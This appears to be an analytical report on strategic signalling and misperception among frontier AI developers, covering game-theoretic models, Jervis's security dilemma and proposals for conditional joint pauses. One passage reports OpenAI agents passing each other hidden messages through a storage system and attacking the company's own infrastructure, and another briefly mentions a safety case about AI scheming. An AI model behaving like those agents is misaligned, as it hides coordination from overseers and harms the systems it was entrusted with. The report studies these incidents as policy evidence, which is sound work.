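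Mowshowitz's objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that Anthropic's example may improve other companies' practices, but argues that by racing, Anthropic also makes them race. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are, the improvement doesn't justify the added racing. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

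Amodei defends building the technology partly by arguing that abstaining would achieve little, because others would build it nearly as fast. An opportunist would give the same reason. One company's restraint may also achieve more than he suggests. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers still achieves 27% of what a common rule would.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The January essay gives a more specific example. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. No law required companies to keep such filters, and Amodei worried that competitors would remove theirs to save money. The filters are fairly good evidence because a rival can buy access to Claude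 and test whether they work, although it has to take the 5% figure on trust.

Amodei also reports that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold during a year in which it openly disagreed with the American government about AI policy. He meant to reassure other companies that they could afford to speak up. But a rival that had admired Anthropic's outspokenness as a sacrifice should now think Anthropic gave up very little. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

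### What a rival can infer from mixed behaviour

Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator or an opportunist, so the odds are 1 to 1. The rival then sees the developer doing serious safety research. If 90% of conditional cooperators and 80% of opportunists would do such research, the rival should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The rival also sees the developer expanding rapidly. If 90% of conditional cooperators and 95% of opportunists would expand, it should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The odds are now about 1.07 to 1, which means a 52% probability that the developer is a conditional cooperator. The rival has therefore learned almost nothing about the developer's type, even though safety research and expansion are two of the most expensive things the developer does.

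Now suppose the developer postpones a profitable launch, though no failure has forced it to, and lets an outside auditor confirm that the model was ready. If 60% of conditional cooperators but only 20% of opportunists would do this, the odds triple to 3.2 to 1, and the probability that the developer is a conditional cooperator rises to 76%. If it instead launches on schedule, as 40% of conditional cooperators and 80% of opportunists would, the odds halve and the probability falls to 35%.

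All these percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes independence, meaning that among developers of the same type, those that take one action are no more or less likely to take another. Real developers often violate this assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI each supported three state safety laws. If 90% of conditional cooperators and 60% of opportunists would support such a law, support for one law raises the estimated chance that a developer is a conditional cooperator from 50% to 60%, and support for all three would raise it to 77% if the decisions were independent. But a company that has decided to back transparency laws in general will probably back all three, in which case the estimate should stay close to 60%.

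A rival can also learn more from a combination of actions than from each action separately. If conditional cooperators increase their safety research in proportion to their computing power while opportunists let it lag behind, the ratio of safety research to computing power will reveal more than either amount alone. To use this ratio, a rival would need comparable figures from every developer, and developers rarely publish them.

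A conditional cooperator that distrusts its rivals will race, so even a good estimate of a developer's type does not reliably predict its conduct. Suppose that conditional cooperators would be cautious 85% of the time and opportunists never. The estimated 76% chance that the developer is a conditional cooperator then implies only a 65% chance that it will be cautious. That is just below the two-thirds that a rival needs to justify caution in the assurance game, so a rival that believed the postponed launch was sincere might still be right to race.

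An essay should usually change a rival's estimate of a developer's intentions less than a postponed launch does. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's January essay a "mild positive update on Anthropic" and entirely consistent with what Amodei had said and done before. A small update seems right, because Anthropic gave up little by publishing the essay and an attentive reader would have learned little from it.

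### Signals that nobody meant to send

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that companies cannot choose which of their actions others treat as signals. Anything visible may count, including what a company leaves unsaid. Rosenstock begins with a simple game in which a sender sees how a coin landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who must guess the result. If both benefit from a correct guess, they can arrive at a shared code by trial and error, even if the messages meant nothing at first. But when there are more possible facts than messages, one message has to stand for several facts.

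Rivals have difficulty reading the intentions of a developer with six aims, because a single action can serve most of them. Buying computing power helps a company stay at the frontier, grow, strengthen its country and do safety research. Altman seems to know that such purchases are hard to interpret. He concedes that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and explains that the company wants everybody to share in AI's benefits. He may be sincere, but Anthropic and Google still have to prepare for a competitor with that much computing power.

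Omissions can be just as ambiguous. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. Rivals can't tell from the edit alone whether a lawyer was shortening the sentence or the board was lowering its standards. Rosenstock would advise them not to assume the worst, since a signal can mislead even when the sender didn't intend it to, or didn't intend anything at all. The same caution applies to reassuring statements, because the people who write a company's ethical principles may describe their own intentions honestly and still give outsiders no idea how the company will behave.

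Rosenstock concludes that nobody can detect intentions directly, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. For example, a gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are easier to fake, because harmless frogs can copy them. A reliable signal can also become less reliable once people start to reward it. Mowshowitz suspects that something similar may happen with Amodei's practice of asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Applicants know that Anthropic looks for people who share its culture, so they may exaggerate how much a responsible practice mattered to them. The companies they turned down would then overestimate its value in recruiting.

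### Publishing which aim gives way

A developer with several aims can make its strategy clear to rivals by publishing which aims take priority over others, under what observable conditions, and who decides. It does not need to rank every aim, because a rival considering a joint slowdown mainly needs to know whether the developer would put that slowdown ahead of commercial growth and national advantage. Existing statements provide only part of this information.

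| Statement | What gives way | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Competition with a rival | A value-aligned, safety-conscious rival is close to AGI first | Not stated |
| Altman's principles, April 2026 | OpenAI's further work | Serious problems require a joint solution | Not stated |
| Amodei's January essay | Some speed | Democracies are comfortably ahead of authoritarian states | Not stated |
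| Amodei's June essay | A model's release | Outside testing leads to a finding of unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government |
| Musk's remark, September 2026 | Public release, but not research | Not stated | Developers |

Amodei's June proposal is the most complete, but it describes a law he wants, not what Anthropic will do without one. His January condition depends heavily on one undefined word. He has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Assuming a month's pause shortens that lead by a month, Anthropic could pause for 3 to 9 months if Amodei would feel comfortable with a 3-month lead. If he would want 9 months, it could pause for at most 3, and perhaps not at all. A competitor that wanted to propose a joint pause would have to guess which margin he had in mind.

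A developer with several aims might make its intentions clear by stating that it will give up revenue by postponing larger training runs for up to three months if two named competitors do the same. It could add that it will resume early if a Chinese model matches its own on a named test, and that its board will decide and publish the vote. Competitors would then know what to expect, even if the developer's motives were as mixed as before. But an opportunist could publish the same statement, so rivals would still need some reason to believe the developer would follow it, such as a law or a penalty for breaking it.

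Maas's account of his own views shows that a few rules can describe a complicated position. He would keep his portfolio by default. If powerful AI were extremely close and the technical problem of making it safe looked reasonably solvable, he would switch to policies written explicitly for such systems and engineering to make the first one safe. If that problem looked nearly hopeless, he would switch to containment. These conditions depend on his beliefs, which outsiders can't observe. A reader suggested that he list the evidence that should change people's minds about each approach, including events they might see in the coming years, and Maas agreed to try. Developers could do the same for each of their aims.

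Such a list would have made it easier to foresee Anthropic's change of position in 2026. Amodei wrote in January that much stronger action might become necessary if evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared, but he did not say what would count as such evidence. By September he had decided that it had appeared, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. A careful reader of the January essay could have guessed the direction of the change but not its timing.

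### Secrecy, internal disagreement and new leaders

Published priorities are of little use to rivals if only the developer can tell when the conditions are met. In its Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Those concerns may be a good reason for secrecy, but rivals cannot distinguish them from a wish to protect a commercial advantage. A developer can partly avoid this problem by choosing public triggers, such as the launch of a competitor's model, instead of internal test results. However, public triggers come late, because a competitor may have used its model internally for months before launching it.

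Precise conditions can also be exploited. If OpenAI announced exactly what evidence of progress would oblige it to help a rival, the rival could exaggerate its progress to get the help. If a developer announced that it would tolerate competitors exceeding a shared limit by up to 10%, an opportunist would exceed it by 9%. A developer therefore has an honest reason to keep some thresholds vague. But a cautious rival will then plan for the least favourable plausible threshold, so vagueness loses some of the trust that publishing the conditions was meant to create.

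Internal disagreement makes it hard to know whose statements to believe. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Anthropic researchers warned days before the September essay that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A competitor could infer that Amodei was responding to pressure from his staff, or that the whole company had long agreed. The warning would be more useful to a competitor that knew who approved training runs. If senior researchers had to approve them, their alarm would make a delay more likely, but if the chief executive decided alone, his own views would matter much more.

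It is also unclear how far an executive's essay commits the company. Amodei publishes his essays on a personal website, and Altman's principles appear on OpenAI's website under his name. Anthropic released its legislative proposal with the June essay, so that essay deserves more weight as a statement of company policy than the January one. A developer could remove the doubt by having its board formally adopt the priorities, which would also show a rival that more than one person had agreed to them.

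Board approval would also help when leadership changes, since a new chief executive would inherit the priorities and need the board's consent to drop them. Altman has promised that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observes that the same principle explicitly reserves the right to change course. OpenAI could keep Altman's promise and still surprise its rivals, because he didn't say that the explanation would come before the change.

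Rivals should therefore treat even a clear set of priorities as temporary. Suppose a developer's leadership has a 20% chance of changing each year, and new leaders abandon the old priorities half the time. The priorities then have a 90% chance of lasting one year and an 81% chance of lasting two, the period in the Charter's example.

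## When do ambiguous signals cause misperception and conflict?

Ambiguous signals cause conflict when developers that would rather cooperate interpret them as hostile and respond with hostility, giving each other new reasons for suspicion. Between companies, conflict means releasing models faster, weakening safeguards, retaliating over staff or access to products, suing, or lobbying for rules that hurt a competitor. For example, Google sped up its internal reviews after ChatGPT appeared. Between states, conflict can also mean sabotage or preventive attacks, which are meant to stop an adversary before it becomes too strong.

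Evidence about companies comes from their launches, lawsuits and policies, which rarely show what anyone believed at the time. Predictions of what states would do over AI rest mostly on simulations and argument. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players very commonly stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end. The paper describes such thefts as one of the most likely triggers of war late in an AI race. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) advises a hypothetical American government project to plan for sabotage and threats of military action. The advice is sensible, but neither source can show how likely states are to fight over AI.

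### How self-protection alarms others

The theory of misperception also comes from the study of states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about that, but that they often overlooked how their own navy could already cut off German trade.

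The security dilemma can start a spiral in which one state arms out of fear, a second sees this as hostile and arms too, and the first then feels its fear was justified. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls the dilemma the "rational foundation" of Jervis's spiral model, because states that want only security can end up competing even when they all act rationally.

A spiral gets worse when leaders assume everyone knows their intentions are peaceful. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections could only be evidence of aggression. A developer sure of its own good intentions could make the same mistake by treating a competitor's acceleration as proof of greed when the competitor is afraid of being left behind.

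Jervis expects the dilemma to be milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI companies' preparations are hard to tell apart, since the same computing power can test a model for dangers or train its successor. But the companies are better off than states on the first condition, because a company that falls behind may lose customers but cannot be invaded. Jervis also points out that states that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before reacting. By the same logic, Google, with its many other businesses, should find it easier to wait than a company whose survival depends on its next model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to unsafe development, as its title indicates, which is the behaviour one would fear from the weaker company, although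 an idealised race leaves out much of what a real company has to consider.

Some rivals would compete even if they understood each other perfectly, so a race between AI developers is not in itself evidence of misperception. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) gives the example of two states that each feel secure only with the larger army, so that no reassurance can satisfy both. Two developers are in the same position if each thinks AI will be safe only if it develops the technology first. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise race when AGI has negative expected value, although none of them is wrong about the others.

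### Why the same evidence supports opposite beliefs

People tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is unclear and they are confident in their theory. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colour, such as a red spade, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Jervis argues that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, because both men fitted the evidence to what they already believed.

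In August 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had to interpret an unclear account of OpenAI's training. OpenAI staff had told a security conference how their agents left each other messages in a software storage system and later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. The staff did not make clear whether OpenAI had returned to an earlier version of the model or kept training the one that had learned to do this. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had kept training it, and called this wildly irresponsible. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) repeated the conclusion but added that he had no inside knowledge and urged OpenAI to say what it had done. A competitor that already considered OpenAI reckless might not have waited for an answer, while one that trusted OpenAI might have assumed it had gone back to the earlier version.

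Jervis proposes that governments usually see others as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. AI companies may be less prone to this because their staff often move between competitors and know how disorganised those companies can be. But AI agents could make the problem worse by acting in ways their developers did not intend. In the 1880s, American and German officials in Samoa behaved more provocatively than either government wanted, and each government tended to assume that the other's officials were following orders. Similarly, if one developer's agents broke into a competitor's systems during a faulty test, the competitor would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident.

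Jervis recommends writing down in advance what evidence would count against one's theory, and having somebody argue for the unpopular view. Before a rival's next launch, for example, a developer could write down how it would expect a careful company to act differently from a careless one. This would make it harder to treat whatever happened as confirmation of what it already believed.

A developer can also be too trusting. Many British leaders thought misunderstandings had helped cause the First World War, so they were inclined to believe Hitler had limited grievances that they could settle. Jervis judges that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but that with Hitler it "helped destroy Europe". Similarly, a developer that knows about spirals might excuse an opportunistic rival's broken promises as the result of fear.

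Some suspicion is therefore prudent. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer loses 2 points if it wrongly trusts its rival but only 1 if it wrongly suspects it, so it must be two-thirds sure that its rival will be cautious before caution is the better choice. If it races because it is only 60% sure, it has made a mistake only if the evidence justified more confidence.

### What cooperative steps reveal

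Rivals can learn about each other by first cooperating on something limited. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed how states that distrust each other can build trust through costly signals. A cooperative step is reassuring if a trustworthy state would risk it and an untrustworthy one would not. Such a step can be more informative than giving up money, because an untrustworthy state that takes it also gives up a chance to exploit its rival.

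Suppose two developers hold a trial, such as a short joint pause, before the main stage. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other is an opportunist. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier games, where racing against a cautious rival is worth 3 to a conditional cooperator and 5 to an opportunist. A conditional cooperator will be cautious in the main stage only if both developers were cautious in the trial, while an opportunist will race regardless. The table shows a developer's average payoff, assuming that its rival is cautious in the trial only if that rival is a conditional cooperator.

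| Trial's share of the stakes | Cooperator: cautious in trial | Cooperator: races in trial | Opportunist: cautious in trial | Opportunist: races in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

If the trial carries 20% of the stakes, the opportunist does better by pretending to cooperate, so good behaviour reveals nothing. At 80%, even the conditional cooperator finds caution too risky. At 60%, only the conditional cooperator is cautious, so two such developers can then cooperate in the main stage. Without the trial they would not have cooperated, because each was only 50% sure that the other was a conditional cooperator. With these payoffs, the trial works only if it carries between half and two thirds of the stakes.

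That is a large step. Jervis favours breaking a large transaction into many small ones, but for a different reason. Each side then loses little if the other cheats, and gains less by cheating once than by continuing to cooperate. Small steps can therefore lead an opportunist to cooperate without revealing its opportunism, if it expects many more of them. Rivals would learn little from a two-week pause about how the same company would behave when it had a chance to win the whole market.

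### How misreadings undo cooperation

A developer can also misread its rival at every step. Suppose two developers choose between caution and racing for each new model, and each copies what it thinks the other did last time. Each misreads the other 5% of the time, whether the other was cautious or raced. If both have been cautious and one mistakes the other's caution for racing, it races on the next model. The other copies it one model later, while the first returns to caution. They keep taking turns racing until another error makes both cautious again or makes both race at once.

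Let *q* be the share of rounds in which each developer is cautious in the long run. It is cautious when it correctly sees caution or mistakes racing for caution, so:

*q* = 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

The solution is *q* = 1/2, so each developer ends up racing half the time, although both would prefer to cooperate. A lower error rate only delays the decline, because the solution is the same at any rate above zero. Two developers that start out cautious will each still be cautious about 67% of the time after ten rounds, so cooperation would decline less in a race that lasted only a few generations of models.

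Forgiveness helps much more than accuracy. If each developer ignores a third of the racing it thinks it sees, it is cautious whenever it sees caution, which happens with probability 0.05 + 0.9*q*, and a third of the rest of the time:

*q* = 0.05 + 0.9*q* + (0.95 − 0.9*q*)/3

The solution rises to about 92%. In the assurance game, each developer's average payoff then increases from 2.25 to about 3.60 per round.

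A developer that simply copies its rival is cautious in 5% of rounds against an opportunist that always races, and only by mistake. A developer that forgives a third of the time is cautious in about 37% of rounds. Forgiving lowers its average payoff from 1.90 to 1.27 and raises the opportunist's from 2.15 to 3.10. If all conditional cooperators forgave at this rate, each would gain about 1.35 per round with another cooperator and lose about 0.63 with such an opportunist. They should therefore forgive if they think there is at least a 32% chance that a rival is a cooperator.

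Too much forgiveness encourages an opportunist to race. If a developer forgives a third of the time, the opportunist can earn about 3.87 by always being cautious, so it has no reason to race constantly. Once the developer forgives more than about 62% of apparent racing, constant racing earns more. These results assume that the game continues and the opportunist cares about later rounds. *To regulate or not* (2019) examines whether reciprocity can promote safety in an AI race, where unsafe developers have the advantage of moving first. If a developer can win the race in one round, its rival has no later round in which to respond.

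### Why rivals may ignore a genuine warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, explains why a developer might not welcome a rival's warning about a serious danger. In the model, two competing labs each have a private warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that the other has exaggerated the danger to slow it down.

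The labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which both set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Hysteresis means that a system's behaviour depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lab would do the safety project at a 10% risk of disaster if the other did it too, but would go first only at 40%. Now both receive convincing evidence that the risk is 30%. They will continue the project if they are already doing it, but if they are racing, they will keep racing even though both believe the evidence.

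Selective disclosure gives rivals another reason to doubt a lab's warnings. Suppose a test raises an alarm 60% of the time if a danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, and a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. An alarm from a single test should raise the rival's estimate to 60%. But if the lab ran ten independent tests and disclosed only an alarming result, the estimate should rise to just 28%, because ten tests would produce at least one alarm 65% of the time even if the danger weren't real. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran may also discount an honest warning. A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe can therefore lead rivals to distrust all the evidence it shares.

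The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself, probably because a lab gains little from an exaggeration that the rival will soon expose. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, Anthropic could compare the claim with what it knew about Mythos. A developer a year behind would have had to rely on OpenAI's word. But the rivals best able to check a warning are also the closest competitors, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers have the strongest reason to cut corners when the race is close and they know each other's capabilities.

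*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also assesses whether labs could manipulate existing warning systems, and offers a simple way to score warnings. The scoring draws on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. A common score could make it harder for a lab to cherry-pick its most frightening result, but only if the labs agreed on the tests before they knew the results.

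### Chinese progress after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had matched American companies for about $5.6 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. The $5.6 million figure came from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3. It covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated in the report that it excluded prior research and experiments. People who compared the figure with an American company's whole budget misjudged DeepSeek's costs, not its intentions.

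The competition was real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In March 2025 OpenAI told the American government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri instead argues that if a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it. The narrowing gap fits both this argument and the argument for racing, so it could not settle whether to race. Abiri adds that companies have an interest in the argument for speed because they prefer freedom to accountability.

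Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea of a race with China. They note that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies as one of his first acts in office, and that the White House later published a plan titled "Winning the Race". The belief in a race clearly influenced American policy, but Trump rescinded the requirements on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model cannot have caused that decision. At most, R1 strengthened a belief the government already held.

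Two American weapons programmes offer stronger evidence of misperception. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the United States built the atomic bomb partly for fear of a German one, but Germany had decided against a comparable project in 1942. The United States later built up its long-range missiles to close a "missile gap", although the Soviet Union had decided against such a build-up in 1958. The United States misjudged what both countries were building, but it was right to see them as enemies. It was at war with Germany, and the war would have continued even if each side had known exactly what weapons the other was building.

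Jervis argues that a rival's behaviour alone rarely reveals whether fear or ambition is driving it, and that historians need archives to find out. Nobody outside DeepSeek has comparable evidence about why it is competing. So although many Americans plainly misread DeepSeek's costs, the claim that Americans have misread its intentions remains unproven.

### Do calls for a slowdown serve incumbents?

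The suspicion that companies use safety warnings to manipulate others is older than the calls for a slowdown in 2026. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that talk of an AI doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation. Some later critics accused the companies of almost the opposite: using warnings to obtain restrictions that would protect their lead. Either charge could be true of a particular company. But someone who is ready to see manipulation whether a warning weakens or strengthens regulation will find it very hard to recognise a sincere warning.

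The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and calls the timing no coincidence. If a company completes two funding rounds a year, a randomly timed essay has about a 9% chance of being followed by one within seventeen days. Amodei published at least four long essays in 2026, which raises the chance of at least one such match to about 32%. The timing is therefore weak evidence of a sales pitch. It also doesn't show that the essay was insincere, since an executive can believe a warning and expect it to please investors.

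A slowdown could hurt some companies even if the warnings behind it were sincere. If every developer stopped where it was, the leader would keep its lead and a challenger that expected to catch up would lose its chance. The challenger might therefore refuse to slow down even if it believed the warning and understood the leader's motives. Better communication alone wouldn't resolve this conflict of interest.

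Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April 2026, then endorsed a slowdown in September. Both explanations fit this change. He may have come to believe the warnings because OpenAI could verify them after its own agents' break-ins that summer, which would fit the early-warning model. But OpenAI also had more to gain from a general slowdown once it had to pause its own training.

### The case for deliberate ambiguity

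A developer may have good reasons to remain unclear. Jervis notes that if others think a state has little choice but to cooperate, they can exploit it by threatening to withdraw unless it offers them more. Similarly, a developer that revealed how badly it wanted a joint slowdown might have to make most of the concessions. A developer may also need to hide details of a dangerous capability from attackers.

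Information about capabilities can provoke a rush to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification could stabilise the early stages of a race to AGI but fail near the end, because a rival that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. It therefore recommends combining verification with some way of sharing the prize.

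Knowing quickly whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for that confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore remove an outcome in which both firms stop early. Even faster detection restores that outcome, because a firm that keeps racing no longer gains enough before its rival finds out.

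These arguments justify some secrecy about capabilities, timing and bargaining positions. They give a developer much less reason to be vague about how it would respond to a rival's restraint, because a rival willing to cooperate conditionally needs some assurance, though not certainty, that its caution will be returned. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that because a race between states to superintelligence would be so dangerous, verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. Similarly, in the assurance game, raising the value of mutual caution from 4 to 10 lowers how sure a developer needs to be of its rival from 67% to 22%.

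Ambiguity is most dangerous under the following conditions:

- A small lead could decide the race, so a developer cannot afford to wait until a rival's intentions become clear.
- Rivals cannot distinguish safety work from an attempt to win, for example when a developer buys a large amount of computing power without saying what it is for.
- Rivals already expect hostility and have no trusted way to ask about an unexplained act, such as an intrusion by a developer's agents.
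- Developers retaliate after every apparent breach and have no rule for forgiving one.
- A state does not know what would lead an adversary to use force. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that such uncertainty increases the pressure for pre-emptive strikes. Jervis warned of a similar danger between nuclear powers, whose leaders might come to see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

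## Can developers make restraint conditional on one another?

Developers can make restraint conditional on one another if each promises to slow down once named rivals have made the same promise, and somebody can check that they all keep it. By early December 2026, several developers had said they wanted to slow down together, but none appears to have published such a promise that specified all its terms.

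Anthropic came closest to making its restraint conditional on its rivals' in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that could design its own successor. It wrote that if companies could verify one another's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

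### The parts of a conditional commitment

The table sets Anthropic's statement beside an invented version that would tell rivals what to do.

| Part | Anthropic's statement | A version that rivals could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Other developers at or near the frontier | OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| What each must do | Slow down or temporarily pause | Start no training run above a stated amount of computation |
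| What triggers it | The others verifiably slow down or pause | All four companies have signed by March 1 |
| When it ends | Left open | After 90 days, unless all four renew it |
| What follows a breach | Left open | The offender owes 5% of a year's revenue, and the others may resume at once |

Anthropic's statement was more a forecast of its own behaviour than a promise. Anthropic knew that terms were missing, and wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A competitor could not have relied on the statement, but could have learned from it what Anthropic would want to negotiate.

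The number of developers that must join strongly affects whether a pause starts. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of joining, a pause that requires all five has a 33% chance of starting, while one that requires at least four has a 74% chance. The lower threshold may leave one developer racing, so the others have to decide beforehand whether they could tolerate that.

Developers that agree to a conditional pause on training need to penalize a breach, not just resume training themselves. Otherwise, a developer caught after two months of secret training keeps a two-month lead.

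### How a vague condition lets everyone wait

Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two pause. They all keep their promises if all three pause, but also if none does, because nobody's condition has been met. Each can sincerely say it is waiting for the others. A promise that takes effect once all three have signed avoids this problem, because each developer can sign before slowing down, and all the obligations then begin on the same day.

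Vague terms give developers more reasons to wait. If Anthropic thinks "at or near the frontier" includes a Chinese company four months behind, it will wait for that company, while OpenAI may think the condition covers only American companies. They could also disagree about whether a developer that has cut its research by a tenth has slowed down.

Developers that are willing to pause may still race unless their willingness is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the others are willing, knows that they know it is willing, and so on. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that OpenAI would pause if it trusted Anthropic, but only 60% sure that OpenAI does trust it. Anthropic should then put the chance that OpenAI pauses at 54%, which is below the two-thirds needed to justify caution in the assurance game.

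A public statement can help because each developer knows the others have seen it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might advance faster than humans could control it and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

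Common knowledge that developers need a way to slow down is weaker than common knowledge that they are willing to do so. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but did not promise to use them. After July, a developer could be fairly sure that influential people at its competitors wanted the option to slow down, but it still couldn't tell whether their companies would take it.

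### A model of a binding pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pledge that developers may refuse but must not break. Two developers race for a large prize, which they share if they finish together. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1. A developer that works unsafely avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but loses everything with probability *p*.

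The prize is so large that other earnings hardly matter. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, but only if it avoids disaster. It also finishes *s* times as fast, so its average earnings per round are *s*(1 − *p*) and *s*(1 − *p*)/2 times the prize. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*)/2. Yet unsafe conduct tends to spread as long as its earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to more than a safe developer's:

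3*s*(1 − *p*)/2 > 1/2

When *s* is 1.5, both developers do better by acting safely once the risk exceeds 33%, but unsafe conduct tends to prevail until the risk reaches 78%. Between these two levels of risk, developers need some way to hold one another to safe conduct.

The pledge is a promise to work safely that takes effect only if both developers make it. Han and colleagues consider five strategies, which this report renames.

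| Strategy | Joins the pledge? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely if its rival has joined and unsafely otherwise, and punishes a rival that joins and cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | Does the same but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always works unsafely |
| Loner | No | Always works safely |

In a simulated population of 100 developers, each tends to copy strategies that earn more. Open risk-takers come to dominate when the risk of disaster is low, enforcers when it is moderate, and loners when it is high. In the range where developers would do better if all worked safely but are tempted not to, allowing pledges reduces unsafe work more than punishment alone does. Enforcers succeed there because they race against rivals that refuse to pledge and punish those that pledge and cheat, so neither gains an advantage.

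The result depends on how much the punishment slows the cheat and the developer that enforces it. There is less unsafe work when the cheat loses 1 unit of speed and the enforcer loses 0.3 than when both lose 1, and some cheats survive in the second case. Han and colleagues also let an outside institution do the punishing. A penalty of 1 cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. With a penalty of 0.5, the pledge works less well because the cheat is as fast as a safe developer and still avoids the cost of safety.

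In the model, punishment depends only on what a developer actually did, not on whether the breach was detected. Breaches inside a company's data centres are hard to detect. As with a forfeit, missing half of all breaches would probably weaken the pledge about as much as halving the penalty.

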